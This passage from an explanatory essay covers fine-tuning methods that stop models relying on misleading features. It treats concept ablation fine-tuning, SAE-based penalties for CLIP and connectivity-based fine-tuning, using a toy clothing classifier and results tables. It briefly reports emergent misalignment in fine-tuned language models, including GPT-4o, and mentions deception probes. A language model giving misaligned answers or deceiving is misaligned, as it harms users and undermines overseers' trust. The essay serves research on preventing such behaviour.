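Ablation sets $t$ to 0, so the gradient for $\beta_t$ is 0 and $\beta_t$ doesn't change. If both weights start at 0, training has to raise $\beta_s$ to 1. When the ablation ends, the texture is restored, but its weight is still 0, so a knitted slipper scores 0. The slipper scored 0.8 in the earlier calculation, where training favoured the feature that pretraining had made stronger.

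Casademunt and colleagues applied the method to three fine-tuning tasks, including one that causes emergent misalignment. On that task, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the training data. They didn't change the training data or use examples of the situations where the model had misbehaved. Someone still had to recognise the unwanted directions, and if they mislabelled one, training could block something useful.

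In the toy calculation, the method would also fail if another direction, such as one for wool, carried the same information and were not ablated, because training could then put the weight on that direction. If the texture direction overlapped with the one for sleeves, ablating it would also weaken the sleeve feature, which the shop wants the classifier to use. And if $\beta_t$ were already 0.8 before fine-tuning, it would stay at 0.8 because its gradient would be 0.

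Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tune with a penalty on any SAE latent that becomes active on a picture where it was inactive before fine-tuning. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's activations that the SAE's dictionary can't describe. The model can still change how strongly it uses the features that were already active on a picture. To stop misclassifying a fire truck as a pickup, for instance, it can strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint".

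This method matched or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, and on altered versions of it. It needs no labels for the latents, so wrong labels can't affect it. But it doesn't distinguish good features from bad ones, so the model could still strengthen a knitted-texture feature from pretraining.

### Why clean examples can leave a cue in place

Fine-tuning on examples without the misleading cue is another remedy, but it can fail, as Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They trained image classifiers on pictures of ten kinds of object, adding to most of the pictures a small box whose position indicated the kind of object. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 pictures without boxes.

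The table gives the results for classifiers that had seen the box in 60% of their original training pictures. For the last column, the researchers kept the box but replaced the picture with one of a different object, so a high number means the classifier followed the box. Guessing would give 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, wrong picture |
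|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did best on clean pictures, but the classifier still relied on the box whenever there was one. Someone who tested only on clean pictures would choose this method without seeing that reliance.

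The gradient for the texture weight explains this too. Suppose the shop's classifier starts with weights of 0.8 for texture and 0.2 for sleeves, and the shop fine-tunes it on fleece sweaters and leather shoes. None of these is knitted, so $t$ is always 0, which makes the gradient 0 and leaves the texture weight at 0.8. Training raises the sleeves weight to 1, so the classifier scores fleece sweaters perfectly, but it still gives a knitted slipper 0.8. A gradient of 0 kept the classifier from learning to rely on texture in concept ablation fine-tuning, but here it preserves a reliance that already exists.

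Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate reduced the classifier's reliance on the box in some of Lubana and colleagues' tests. When the box had been in 90% of the original pictures, the classifier followed the box instead of the picture 90.7% of the time after fine-tuning at a low rate and 46.6% of the time at a medium rate. They warn that a rate high enough to remove the reliance would probably also damage useful features from pretraining.

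The researchers propose connectivity-based fine-tuning as a remedy. After ordinary fine-tuning, mixtures of the old and new weights usually work well. They conjecture that if some mixtures work badly, the two models must rely on different things. Their method therefore trains the model to do well on clean pictures while making mixtures with the old weights do badly on pictures with boxes. It also pulls together the average activations for pictures of the same object with and without the box.

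This method nearly eliminated reliance on the box in the test above, but it worked less well with 100 kinds of object, where accuracy was 42.7% without the cue, 65.0% with it and 36.4% when the cue was random. The method also needs pictures both with and without the cue, so someone must already have identified the cue.

Later evidence from language models is broadly consistent with this account. For example, training on health advice reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but was less effective than training on secure code at stopping the model from writing insecure code. But fine-tuning doesn't always preserve pretrained features. Morelli and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of an image model kept only 19% of the latents that had been active. That figure may exaggerate the loss, because the old dictionary described the new activations very poorly, and some features may have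 moved to different directions rather than disappeared.

Examples that contain the cue but have a label that contradicts it are more useful than examples without the cue. On a knitted slipper, $t$ is 1 and the correct score is 0, so the gradient for the texture weight is $2\beta_t$, and training lowers the weight to 0. Jayabahu's deception probes improved for a similar reason when their training data included rivals as well as allies. The shop should therefore add knitted slippers to its training catalogue and keep some other knitted items, such as hats and scarves, for testing.
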